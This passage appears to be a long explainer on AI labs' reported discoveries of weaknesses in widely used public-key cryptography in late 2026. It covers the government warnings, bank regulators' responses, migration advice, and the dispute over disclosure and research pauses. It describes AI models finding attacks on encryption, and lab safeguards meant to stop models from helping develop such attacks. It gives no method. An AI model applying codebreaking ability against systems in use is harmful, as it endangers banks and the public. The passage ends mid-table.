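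NIST and its counterparts in other countries decide whether to require anything of this kind. When Ryan wrote on 1 December, NIST had not commented on the papers, and he expected the experts to need weeks or months to work out what the papers meant for the standards.

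## What did governments and technology companies say on 2 December, and what did they ask people to do?

On Wednesday 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, US officials confirmed that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting encryption already in use. They didn't identify the companies or the encryption. The officials called for faster migration, and eight technology companies backed them the same day. The Bank of England also pressed British lenders to hurry.

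### Three statements in one day

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and sets the rules for protecting America's secrets. In a notice on 2 December, it advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. The NSA (2022) defined these systems as networks that hold classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work when it first listed post-quantum requirements for them.

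The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA also issued a joint statement for industry and the public. They praised the partnership between government and American technology companies at length, and put the news about encryption in the middle.

Anthropic posted the companies' two-sentence statement on its website. The eight signatories "strongly support" the government's guidance and say they are helping organisations and governments carry it out.

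| Statement | Issued by | Addressed to | Reference to AI companies' discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA notice | The NSA alone | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" |
| Joint statement | White House cyber office, NSA and CISA | Industry and the American public | "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" |
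| Companies' statement | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | Organisations in general | None |

In *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, Eddy (2026) counts nine companies. This may differ from the count on Anthropic's page because of CrowdStrike, a security company that appears in the article's tags but not among the page's signatories.

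The eight companies' statement links to CISA's copy of the joint statement, the calmer of the two government documents. The companies therefore endorsed the advice to migrate, but not the NSA's description of the danger.

Such announcements are unusual. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that he was "fairly surprised to see a warning like this from the NSA" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Oreskovic (2026) wrote in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies* that the companies' statement left many observers wondering whether the danger from AI had arrived early.

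The agencies' vocabulary may have added to the alarm. They attribute the discoveries to "SI companies", where SI stands for super intelligence. AI researchers usually reserve that term for a system that far outperforms the best humans at almost everything, but the US government now uses it for what most people call AI, so the officials were not announcing that anyone had built a superintelligence. In an October press release, the NSA had already mentioned its own Super Intelligence Security Center and a NIST centre with "Super Intelligence" in its name. When Geller (2026) quoted the joint statement in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, he replaced "SI" with "AI" in brackets.

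### "A significant threat", but not an "immediate and widespread" one

In its own notice, the NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the joint statement, the NSA and its partners were calmer and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the latest progress in AI. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to its report in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The three agencies did not answer repeated messages.

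The statements are compatible if read closely. The NSA called the combined danger of the AI discoveries and "the existing concerns about quantum computing" significant, while the joint assessment covers only the AI advances. Some press reports did not make this distinction. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the NSA's sentence directly after the joint statement, as if both came from the same release.

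The officials ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Their wording would allow for an attack that already works against a few obsolete systems, or one that might eventually affect nearly everyone but needs years of further work. It doesn't show that they knew of a narrow attack that works today, because people often write "immediate and widespread" without intending so fine a distinction.

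Differences in audience and time horizon explain much of the rest. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a test for when an organisation should worry. The test adds the years the organisation's data must stay secret to the years it needs to migrate. If the total is greater than the number of years until someone can break the old encryption, the organisation is already late.

The same discovery could seriously threaten an intelligence agency without immediately threatening a bank's customer. Suppose a usable attack is ten years away and migration takes four. An agency whose files must stay secret for 25 years needs 29 years of protection, so it is 19 years short. A bank's login code that expires in a minute needs protection only until the bank has migrated, which leaves six years to spare.

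The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt "once the capabilities become available". The subheading of *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) says the adversaries are waiting for AI breakthroughs to mature, but the NSA's phrase would also cover a large quantum computer.

But their different audiences don't fully explain the difference between the two statements. The NSA wrote in its notice that "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depends on cryptography, so it was not thinking only of classified networks. The joint assessment was explicitly a "current" one, made in consultation with the companies that had disclosed the discoveries. Those companies know the results best, but they also have an interest in avoiding a panic about their own research. The two statements were logically consistent,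 but outsiders could not judge how serious the threat was without knowing which systems it affected and how much an attack would cost.

### Were the officials talking about the lattice papers?

Otto understandably assumed that the NSA's push was linked to Anthropic's disclosures earlier in the week, but Reuters could not establish whether the officials meant those papers or something undisclosed. Anthropic had sent officials the lattice drafts on 16 November, and ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reported that the company had confirmed sharing research with the government.

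The NSA's advice was itself a reason to doubt that the lattice papers fully explained the agency's alarm. It told organisations to adopt its Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), which relies on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards whose mathematics Anthropic's papers call into question. If the agency had been alarmed mainly by an attack on structured lattices, it would hardly have told people to move to them faster. The advice makes much more sense if the newly disclosed weaknesses were in the systems that people were supposed to leave behind.

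The officials also wrote of "companies" in the plural, although only Anthropic had published the lattice attack. This is weaker evidence, because they may have been counting Google, which had published findings on old RSA keys in November. Three days after the officials' statement, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed weaknesses outside the lattice papers.

NIST commented on the evening of 3 December, having said nothing about Anthropic's results since Monday. This was sooner than Ryan had expected, but the government had already had the drafts for more than two weeks. NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It also called it "prudent and urgent" for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in light of what AI tools can now do.

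NIST expressed confidence in the new standards, but not in RSA or elliptic curves, which it was telling people to replace.

### What Google said for itself

Google signed the companies' statement, which supported the government's advice and promised to help people follow it. Several headlines listed Google among the firms raising the alarm, but the two-sentence statement does not indicate whether Google had disclosed a discovery of its own, or even knew what the others had found.

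Google had made a more specific commitment of its own earlier in the year. Otto reports that the company set a 2029 target for completing its migration, a year ahead of the US government's deadline. Google was then concerned about the progress of quantum computers, so the target is not evidence that it knew of an AI breakthrough. The target and the November findings on 1,024-bit RSA show that Google took the risk to older cryptography seriously, but they do not confirm Aaronson's claim.

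### Which systems come first

Alongside its notice, the NSA published a longer advisory with six steps for operators of national security systems. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), a commentary by Mark Dalton, goes through the steps. They are also a reasonable plan for large companies.

1. Make an inventory of every place where the organisation uses cryptography.
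2. Configure secure connections to refuse the weaker options.
3. Set up new certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for the identity of websites and devices.
4. Issue new certificates and sign software again with the new keys.
5. Update firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device.
6. Isolate or closely monitor equipment that nobody can fix.

Operators can do parts of the second step quickly. The step involves moving connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Post-quantum key agreement doesn't work with older versions of TLS, so a server still running TLS 1.2 has to upgrade before it can use ML-KEM.

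*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of which are widely used to secure websites. This alone doesn't show that those methods are broken, because the NSA's rules have long been stricter than commercial practice. For example, they have required the larger P-384 curve for years, while most websites used smaller ones.

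The third and fourth steps take longer because one has to be done before the other. A browser accepts a website's certificate only if it already trusts the authority that signed it, so the new authority's public key has to reach millions of devices before any certificate it signs is useful. An organisation that issued the certificates first would lock out its own users.

Migration was furthest along for key agreement, where the main browsers and several messaging apps had already switched. Signatures were further behind because replacing them was less urgent, since someone who learns to forge a signature can't use it to impersonate a website in the past.

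Firmware is an exception to that reasoning. Many devices contain a public key, or a fingerprint of one, that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. Each time the device starts, it uses that key to check that the manufacturer signed its firmware. Engineers call this a hardware root of trust. If someone learned to forge the signature, they could install malicious firmware that the device would accept as genuine, and the manufacturer might be unable to change the key or the algorithm. A satellite or an industrial controller bought in 2026 may still rely on that key in 2046.

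That is why the NSA asks buyers to insist on post-quantum firmware signatures at the time of purchase, warning that the alternative could be "costly hardware replacement". It also wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power, because post-quantum signatures are large and may not fit on small devices designed for elliptic-curve signatures. At its highest security level, an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature on P-384.

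CNSA 2.0 specifies the highest security levels of both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so its users were already following the advice CIRG gave two days earlier.

### "Immediately" and the calendar

Dalton saw a "strange tension" between the NSA's urgent headline and a list of tasks that would take months or years. He thought the agency was telling people to start immediately, with budgets, managers' attention and the inventory. An organisation that tried to finish immediately would probably cause outages by installing new algorithms on equipment that can't handle them.

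His interpretation fits the dates, because the main deadlines were set before 2 December and the NSA's notice doesn't announce a new one. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reported that the agency aimed to complete the change in national security systems by 2035. President Trump brought the general federal deadline forward in June 2026 with Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks".

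| Who has to act | Date |
|---|---|
| Buyers of new equipment for US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms required from 1 January 2027 |
| Google, under its own plan | Migration complete in 2029 |
| US federal government | Migration complete in 2030, brought forward from 2035 |
| Operators of critical systems in Britain | Upgrade by 2031, under official guidance |

The first of these dates was only 30 days away. The US government was urging everyone to move faster, but its own slow approvals left buyers few products to choose from. US government buyers generally need cryptographic products with a federal certification called FIPS 140-3. Dalton reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had it as of September, and he saw no sign that certification was speeding up.

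Dalton also argued that the remedy is the same however much urgency the AI discoveries add. He is right that organisations should replace RSA, and nobody was proposing that they keep it. But a company with a thousand systems and a small security team has to decide which to replace first. NIST told organisations to start with high-risk and critical systems, which is sound general advice, but the company could choose much better if it knew that a discovery mainly affected one key size or one kind of signature.

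The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) made a similar complaint on 4 December in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He objected that the government wouldn't say which encryption was affected and that the experts who could explain were keeping quiet. He called panic "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades". The experts Geller consulted had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

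### What Britain told its banks

British regulators were worried before the American announcement. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) went online at 13:20 on 2 December, about five hours before Axios published Sabin's report on the NSA notice. It describes a warning from Katharine Braddick, chief executive of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. She said firms should have contingency plans for weaknesses in their cryptography, but that their migration deadlines had not changed.

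A migration plan covers a project with an end date, while a contingency plan covers the day when a bank learns that an algorithm it still uses is unsafe and has to decide which services to suspend, which keys to replace and how to reach its customers in the meantime.

The Bank was more insistent in private. On the same Wednesday it told lenders they needed to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026), which cites a Reuters report of 4 December. It did so at the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) attributes the account to two unnamed people, so the exact wording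 is uncertain. The message is plausible because Clancy had described the Bank pressing the same point at an industry roundtable before the US agencies spoke.

CFi.CN's *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026), a short Chinese news summary, reports that the official deadline for firms to upgrade critical systems is still 2031, but the Bank of England wants the banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system to finish sooner. If one of these banks had to stop payments for a day while it replaced its keys, many others could not settle their accounts.

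According to the summary, Boston Consulting Group expects the upgrade to cost British banks between $625 million and $1.2 billion, and puts worldwide spending at up to $25 billion. HSBC, Britain's largest bank, reportedly told all its technology staff that week to spend the rest of the year strengthening its cyber defences against the added risks from AI, though cyber defence includes much more than replacing encryption.

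### What everyone else could do

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for "urgent action" at the top of its response to the US advisory, but pointed organisations to its existing timetable. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, asked only organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to follow a faster schedule. Others could start by finding out what their cloud provider plans to do, since a small company that rents its computing usually can't change the encryption itself. For "most users and systems", Horne recommended improving security overall and taking "a measured approach" to migration.

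Individuals have even less to configure. They get post-quantum encryption when they update a phone, browser or messaging app, often without noticing. A home router that no longer receives updates is like the equipment in the NSA's sixth step, and replacing it is worthwhile for other reasons too. Paoletto cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches, so turning on two-step login for email is more useful than worrying about lattice cryptography.

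Cryptocurrency owners are in a more difficult position, because updating a wallet app doesn't replace the signatures that protect their coins. On Bitcoin, replacing them requires changing the rules of the whole network. Worried owners can sell much sooner than the network can change, and PYMNTS warned in the headline of an analysis that the AI threat could hit cryptocurrency prices before it hit wallets.

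## What did OpenAI and Anthropic confirm on 5 December, and what did they withhold?

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI posted the same five-paragraph statement on their websites, explaining what US officials had been talking about three days earlier. The companies wrote that the "discoveries" in the NSA's notice were theirs and had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers.

The Financial Times had already reported the main facts on Thursday, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Earlier on Saturday, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings at both labs had prompted the official warnings. But neither company had said so under its own name.

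### What the companies confirmed

Researchers at the two labs "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. In their statement, the labs did not say whether they found the same weakness. There are at least two weaknesses unless both labs found the same one, in which case a strong model can evidently find it without much luck. Either way, both labs succeeded within a few months, so a third could probably do so too.

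"Weakness" is a broad term in cryptography. Since 2011, cryptographers have known of an attack on the full AES-128 cipher about four times faster than trying every key. People still use the cipher because even a quarter of that work is far beyond any computer. The weakness in MD5, a function that once helped secure website certificates, was more serious. Researchers announced in 2004 that they could make two different inputs give the same output, and by the end of 2008 another team had used this kind of attack to forge a certificate authority that browsers would trust.

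The new weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics, so old keys are no safer than new ones. Someone else could have found them years ago and kept quiet. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them, a question the companies do not address.

OpenAI and Anthropic were more specific about what is safe, saying that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Migrating to those standards replaces public-key systems but leaves ciphers like AES in place, so it wouldn't fix a flaw in AES. The new standards also rely on hash functions, and SLH-DSA is built almost entirely from them, so a serious flaw in the main hash functions would probably affect the standards too. By elimination, the weaknesses are very likely in the older public-key systems, chiefly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

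The companies' sentence does not specify which of these systems is affected. It would be equally accurate if the new weaknesses applied only to certain key sizes or curves. Google's November findings, for example, mattered only for 1,024-bit RSA keys.

The companies also don't specify what kind of computer an attacker would need. An ordinary one seems more likely than a quantum one, because cryptographers have long known about Shor's quantum algorithm, and it would be odd to describe a more efficient version of it as a newly found weakness in the mathematics.

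The companies said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". This is slightly firmer than the officials' assurance on 2 December, which ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. It still doesn't rule out an attack that is a year or two away, or one so expensive that only governments would use it, and only against each other.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes the more reassuring view that the statement suggests the companies' technology isn't close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. He may be right, but the companies didn't write that. Most people would call an attack expected next autumn close, even though it isn't immediate.

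Anyone with a suitable computer could check Anthropic's lattice theorems in about an hour, but there is no paper to check for these findings, so outsiders depend on people who have seen the evidence or heard it described. The best support comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Constantin reports that Whitehouse told the Financial Times the discovery was new and "valid". The centre also said that the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use, and Whitehouse saw no immediate threat. The centre belongs to GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, so it has people who can judge such a claim. It isn't clear whether they examined the mathematics themselves or relied on what the Americans told them.

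### What they left out

The companies acknowledge withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They omit several other details without comment.

| Missing detail | Do the companies acknowledge withholding it? | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected systems and key sizes | No | Which keys to replace first |
| Size of the speed-up | No | How much safety margin is left |
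| Cost of attacking a real key | No | Who could afford an attack |
| Type of computer needed | No | Whether anyone could run the attack today |
| Methods | Yes | Whether the findings are correct |
| Exact dates of discovery | Yes | How long the companies and the government have known |

The size of the speed-up matters. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. A hypothetical attack a thousand times faster would still take about 2^118 steps, which nobody could carry out. One a trillion times faster would take about 2^88, which a rich government might consider attempting. A cryptographer could call either attack a weakness, and a company could truthfully say that neither is an immediate threat to the public.

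Johnson similarly writes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the affected systems completely. Without details, he writes, people online speculated that RSA or elliptic curves had already been broken and that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Mowshowitz took the findings seriously but wrote that, to the best of his understanding, "cracked" was not the right word. He thought existing systems were less secure than people had expected and would stay secure for less time.

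Even a modest result might be worth hiding, because other labs would know where to point their models if the affected system were named, so the omissions don't favour the worst interpretation. Readers also can't tell who decided on each omission. The companies say that they reported the weaknesses promptly and then consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". A detail may be missing because a company or officials wanted to protect it, or because nobody knows it yet. The amount of computation an attack needs could easily be unknown if researchers stopped work before they had optimised the attack.

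### Seven months to replace their own keys

Both companies are bringing forward their own migration "from several years out to the first half of 2027", with critical systems finishing sooner. This gives them less than seven months from the statement. Google's target is 2029, and the US government's is 2030.

This commitment is more informative than the reassurances, because it will cost the companies money and they know what they found. It suggests that they would rather not depend on the older systems after mid-2027. But companies that expected a usable attack within weeks would be unlikely to give themselves until June.

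An AI lab has other reasons to hurry, though. It has secrets that foreign intelligence agencies badly want, including the models themselves. It doesn't have as much old equipment as a bank, so it can move faster. It would also look foolish if it urged everyone else to hurry and then took several years itself. So a lab's hurry doesn't show that a bank's encryption will fail in July 2027.

The statement doesn't define what counts as a finished migration. A company can change the keys on its own servers, but it also depends on suppliers, and its website can't use a new kind of certificate until browsers accept it.

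Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They need to do both because a spy who couldn't get the written result might steal the model that helped produce it and have it work on the problem again. How well the new measures work is uncertain. The Financial Times had reported the day before that both companies were still vulnerable to state hackers, according to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026).

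Under the last commitment, the companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Taken literally, this would still allow a good deal of codebreaking. It would not cover Claude's attack on HAWK in July, because HAWK was only a proposed standard, or the two factoring records in September, because engineers used AI to speed up a known method.

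A cryptographer who wants to test a widely used system will have more trouble, because the request may look exactly like an attacker's. The companies don't explain how a model would distinguish the two. Their safeguards also don't affect models that other people build.

### Clayton's statement and other reactions

The White House shared the companies' statement on X with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and chairs the administration's "SI Force" on advanced AI. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes him as calling it "critical that the frontier model companies act responsibly", as they had promised in the White House Accord. He said cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to America's commercial leadership and national security.

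In the quoted passages, Clayton mainly confirms that he, as the country's most senior intelligence official, supported the joint announcement and expected the companies to keep cooperating. He adds no technical information and doesn't say which systems are weak or how urgently anyone should replace them.

An unnamed US official was blunter, telling Caputo and colleagues that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that people didn't need to hoard food. This was a fair answer to the wilder rumours, but it covers only the present, so it doesn't help a bank decide how quickly to migrate.

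Caputo and colleagues interpret Saturday's announcements as an attempt to avoid repeating the confusion of the previous days, when even security experts had struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices had plunged and cybersecurity shares had soared. The companies now described the threat in much the same way as the government, and they made clear that the lattice attack was separate from the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning.

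Few independent experts could add anything to the statement. On 7 December Soghoian added the statement to his post, but his original complaint about official secrecy stood.

The companies cite one independent expert, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. She had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She was defending research in general, so her support doesn't confirm what the labs found. The companies were announcing a security problem, but they also wanted to argue against slowing research. They had also told the government that they needed to move "responsibly and quickly". News reports the next day suggested a reason.

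### What Axios reported the next day

On Sunday 6 December, VandeHei (2026), a co-founder of the news site Axios, reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and "to a lesser extent" Google were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. According to the article, at least three companies had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about their progress, and the labs and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer.

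According to Axios, the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the labs to pause the work. VandeHei didn't know whether all of them had paused. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research. VandeHei also reported that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, and that all three welcomed it.

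The phrase about computing power could mean two things. The labs may have a method that would break a key if run on enough chips, in which case an attacker who obtained the method would need only money to use it. Or the labs may believe that their models would find such a method if they ran for long enough, which would mean that nobody has it yet.

VandeHei's description of rapid progress in mathematics fits the second meaning a little better. So does the request to pause, since stopping research does nothing about a method that already exists. But he doesn't say which meaning he intends or which encryption he is referring to. If it is RSA with 1,024-bit keys, the claim wouldn't be new, because large GPU fleets could already break those keys in September.

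Axios's account and the joint statement are compatible. A lab can find real weaknesses, believe that a large effort would turn them into a break, and still be right that the public faces no immediate threat, because nobody has made that effort. Axios's account does sound more serious, though. Someone who read only the statement could think the labs had found minor flaws and were being careful, but if VandeHei is right, the labs thought a break might be achievable.

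### Did the labs stop looking?

In their statement, the companies do not mention a pause. They write, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they call this best practice. Several news organisations reported that the work had largely stopped. Constantin (2026) gives the order of these reports in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from mathematics that could break encryption. A few days later, The New York Times reported that the NSA was behind pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios and Reuters followed on Sunday.

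Reuters published the most detailed report, which Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). In it, two unnamed people say that all three labs paused their cryptography work at the NSA's request and that the agency was considering broad restrictions on such work. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would become formal requirements. Google's work effectively stopped in November, and one of the two people said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

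These dates allow a rough guess at the timing the companies withheld. In July, Anthropic described its attacks on HAWK and AES as the strongest it had. If that was true, and if its research stopped in October, it found the new weakness between the end of July and October. If the companies reported their findings promptly, as they say, the government would have known for between one and four months before it warned the public. The private talks may have started earlier because of the HAWK attack, which Anthropic had shown to officials before publication. This estimate depends heavily on one anonymous source and gives no date for OpenAI's discovery.

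On a podcast broadcast on Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to endorsing a pause. He called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how people conduct it and who sees the results. When Reuters asked OpenAI about the reported restrictions, the company pointed to the joint statement and declined to say more. Geo News reports that Anthropic and the NSA didn't respond.

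By Tuesday 8 December, the NSA was disputing accounts that it had asked companies to pause this research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Its claim that it isn't slowing AI could be true even if officials had asked companies to halt one narrow kind of work. VandeHei had also attributed the request to "the Trump administration", so it might have come from another part of the government.

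Several news organisations reported a pause, but they may have spoken to some of the same people. Some of those people may have wanted to embarrass the NSA, since Reuters' sources described frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers. The joint statement gives the reports some indirect support, because companies that were free to continue their research would have had little reason to use a security announcement to argue against slowing it down. Someone in government probably asked at least two of the labs to stop or limit the work, but it is uncertain who asked and how completely each lab complied.

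### Google and Aaronson afterwards

Google signed the eight-company statement on 2 December but not the one on 5 December. VandeHei described Google as having a smaller part in the talks, which would explain this if Google had made progress but had no comparable weakness to report. VandeHei might have been referring to Google's published work on 1,024-bit RSA. Google did not respond to Reuters' questions about the pause, so it has neither confirmed nor denied having an unpublished finding. It did act on the government's warning. According to Geo News, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their move to newer encryption.

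Aaronson doesn't appear to have written about the joint statement. His most recent post, from 30 November, is about the lattice result.

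## Was Aaronson right to speak, and were the labs right to wait?

For ten days before the labs confirmed anything, people argued about whether Aaronson should have mentioned the rumour. They also disagreed about how long a company may keep such a finding to itself. The answer differs between the lattice papers, which endangered nobody, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are still withholding.

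### The charges against Aaronson

Aaronson lists the complaints against him in his post of 30 November. A Financial Times newsletter called his earlier post "very annoying", which is fair, since he announced bombshells and then said he couldn't describe them. Hundreds of people on social media called him an irresponsible rumour-monger or worse, and some of the abuse was antisemitic. Someone posting as Bull Meechum demanded that the University of Texas fire him for "peddling in rumors".

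According to Aaronson, Meechum objected that only a quantum computer could threaten encryption. This is wrong, because a good enough algorithm would let ordinary computers break it too. Aaronson adds that Meechum was an investor in D-Wave, which makes quantum computers.

Recht made a more serious case on 1 December, blaming AI companies, "cryptocurrency peddlers" and theoretical computer scientists. He traced the panic from Aaronson's sentence to a claim on X that a company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, then to the Guardian, then to Elon Musk, and then to what he called a "total nothing result" from Anthropic. He was right that the story grew as it spread. But he treated the lattice papers as the only results, and a day later US officials confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries about encryption already in use.

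Aaronson says in his defence that he "refused to lie" when commenters asked him directly, as he has for 21 years, and that he acknowledged what he didn't know. The record supports most of this. The result he had specific information about existed, was theoretical, endangered no one and came out within days. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early talk misread Aaronson.

However, Aaronson could also have declined to discuss the subject. Because he answers nearly everything, that would have been a hint too, but a much less noticeable one. He put the sentence that spread in a post mostly about new theorems, under an all-caps title that was bound to attract attention, rather than in a reply to a commenter. He could have added that he had no information about any danger to systems in use. He wrote something close to that two days later, when the factoring story was already spreading without him.

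Aaronson's sentence gave attackers almost no help, because he named no system and Anthropic had already said in July that it was auditing more of them. But it did alarm people. Michael Parekh (2026), in *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic*, recalls people online telling each other to fill water jugs and print their documents. Musk and the headline writers deserve more of the blame, since they left out the doubts Aaronson had stated. Firing Aaronson would have punished him for a true statement. He was entitled to make it, though he should have worded it more carefully.

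### Disclosure with a patch, and without one

Security researchers handle software flaws through a routine called coordinated disclosure. Suppose a researcher finds that a specially written message lets an attacker take over a phone. She tells the manufacturer privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The manufacturer writes a patch and sends it to customers. When the deadline passes, she publishes the details, usually even if the patch isn't ready. The deadline stops the manufacturer from ignoring her, and publication lets other programmers look for the same mistake in their own code.

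No single manufacturer can fix a flaw in the mathematics of elliptic curves, because nobody owns the curves and thousands of companies build them into their products. Even if NIST withdrew a standard, it couldn't update anyone's servers.

The system can't be patched either, so it has to be replaced, which takes years. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a hash function that helped to secure website certificates. The main browsers didn't stop accepting certificates that used it until 2017. Under a 90-day deadline, the details of an attack would come out before most organisations had finished listing where they use the affected system.

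Even the news that a weakness exists can do harm. Someone who hears that a phone has a bug has to find it before the next update removes it, but a mathematical weakness will still be there when the search ends, and a rival who hears about one learns that the search is worthwhile. Knowing this matters more now that a lab can decide how much computing time to put into a question.

Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the withheld weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography. According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known about it since at least October, and OpenAI managed to replicate it in November. This may show either how much a hint helps, if OpenAI knew what to look for, or how briefly secrecy delays rediscovery, if it didn't. The word "replicate" suggests that OpenAI had a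 hint, but the companies' own statement says that their researchers found weaknesses "separately".

### Two weeks with the lattice papers

These reasons for secrecy hardly apply to the lattice papers. The attack needs an impossibly large quantum computer, so a rival who learned of it couldn't use it. Recht concludes there was "absolutely no need to embargo these results". He thinks Anthropic could have posted the papers online and boasted about them, and nothing would have happened. Aaronson makes a narrower complaint. He doesn't understand why the company didn't release the main paper once the rumours started, since there was no imminent threat.

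Recht undervalues the review. When Anthropic sent out its drafts on 16 November, no outsider had tried to make the attack more efficient. CIRG's members did try, and their assessment reassured people as Anthropic's word alone could not have. Without that assessment, reporters would have had only 541 pages of mathematics and a headline about AI defeating post-quantum encryption. Daniel Simon's claim in August had worried people for nine days before specialists refuted it.

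Aaronson has the better argument. By Friday 27 November the rumour was about RSA, and the reviewers had held the drafts for eleven days. Anthropic could have announced in two sentences that it would soon publish a theoretical result about lattices, and that the result did not threaten any cryptography in use.

Anthropic may have had an awkward reason for saying nothing. If the New York Times has the dates right, the company already knew about the elliptic-curve weakness that weekend. If it had commented, reporters would have asked whether it had found anything else, and it could not truthfully have said no. It could have refused to answer, but people would have read a great deal into that. This explanation is only an inference from the reported dates.

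Recht offers two less charitable explanations that don't fit together very well: that Anthropic ran "a scare campaign" and that it lacks a competent communications team. Parekh discusses a related argument by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in the New York Times that the labs profit from AI panics. On the morning of 30 November, while the RSA rumour was still circulating, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more regulation of advanced AI, and the company's stock jumped. Anthropic said nothing about the rumour until its papers came out that evening. Parekh gives arguments for and against Tufekci's view and leans against it.

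There is little evidence that Anthropic meant to cause a scare. Its announcement said the results had no practical consequences, which a company that wanted a panic would hardly have said. But Anthropic let a frightening story run for a whole weekend when it could have corrected part of the story.

### The weaknesses without a name

The labs have a much stronger case for waiting when it comes to the weaknesses they withheld. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and consulted the government on timing. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. If the method would eventually work on ordinary computers, publishing it now would give every criminal and intelligence agency a head start in attacking the banks and hospitals that have yet to migrate.

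Withholding the name of the affected system is harder to justify. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy. They are the people best able to correct a false rumour, but if they broke that promise, they could lose access to information about the most important event in their field during their careers.

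Naming the system would help both attackers and defenders, and which side it would help more depends on how strongly each responds. In this invented example, naming the system halves the time rivals need to find the attack.

| What happens | Rivals find the attack after | Defenders finish replacing the system after | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody names the system | 18 months | 48 months | 30 months |
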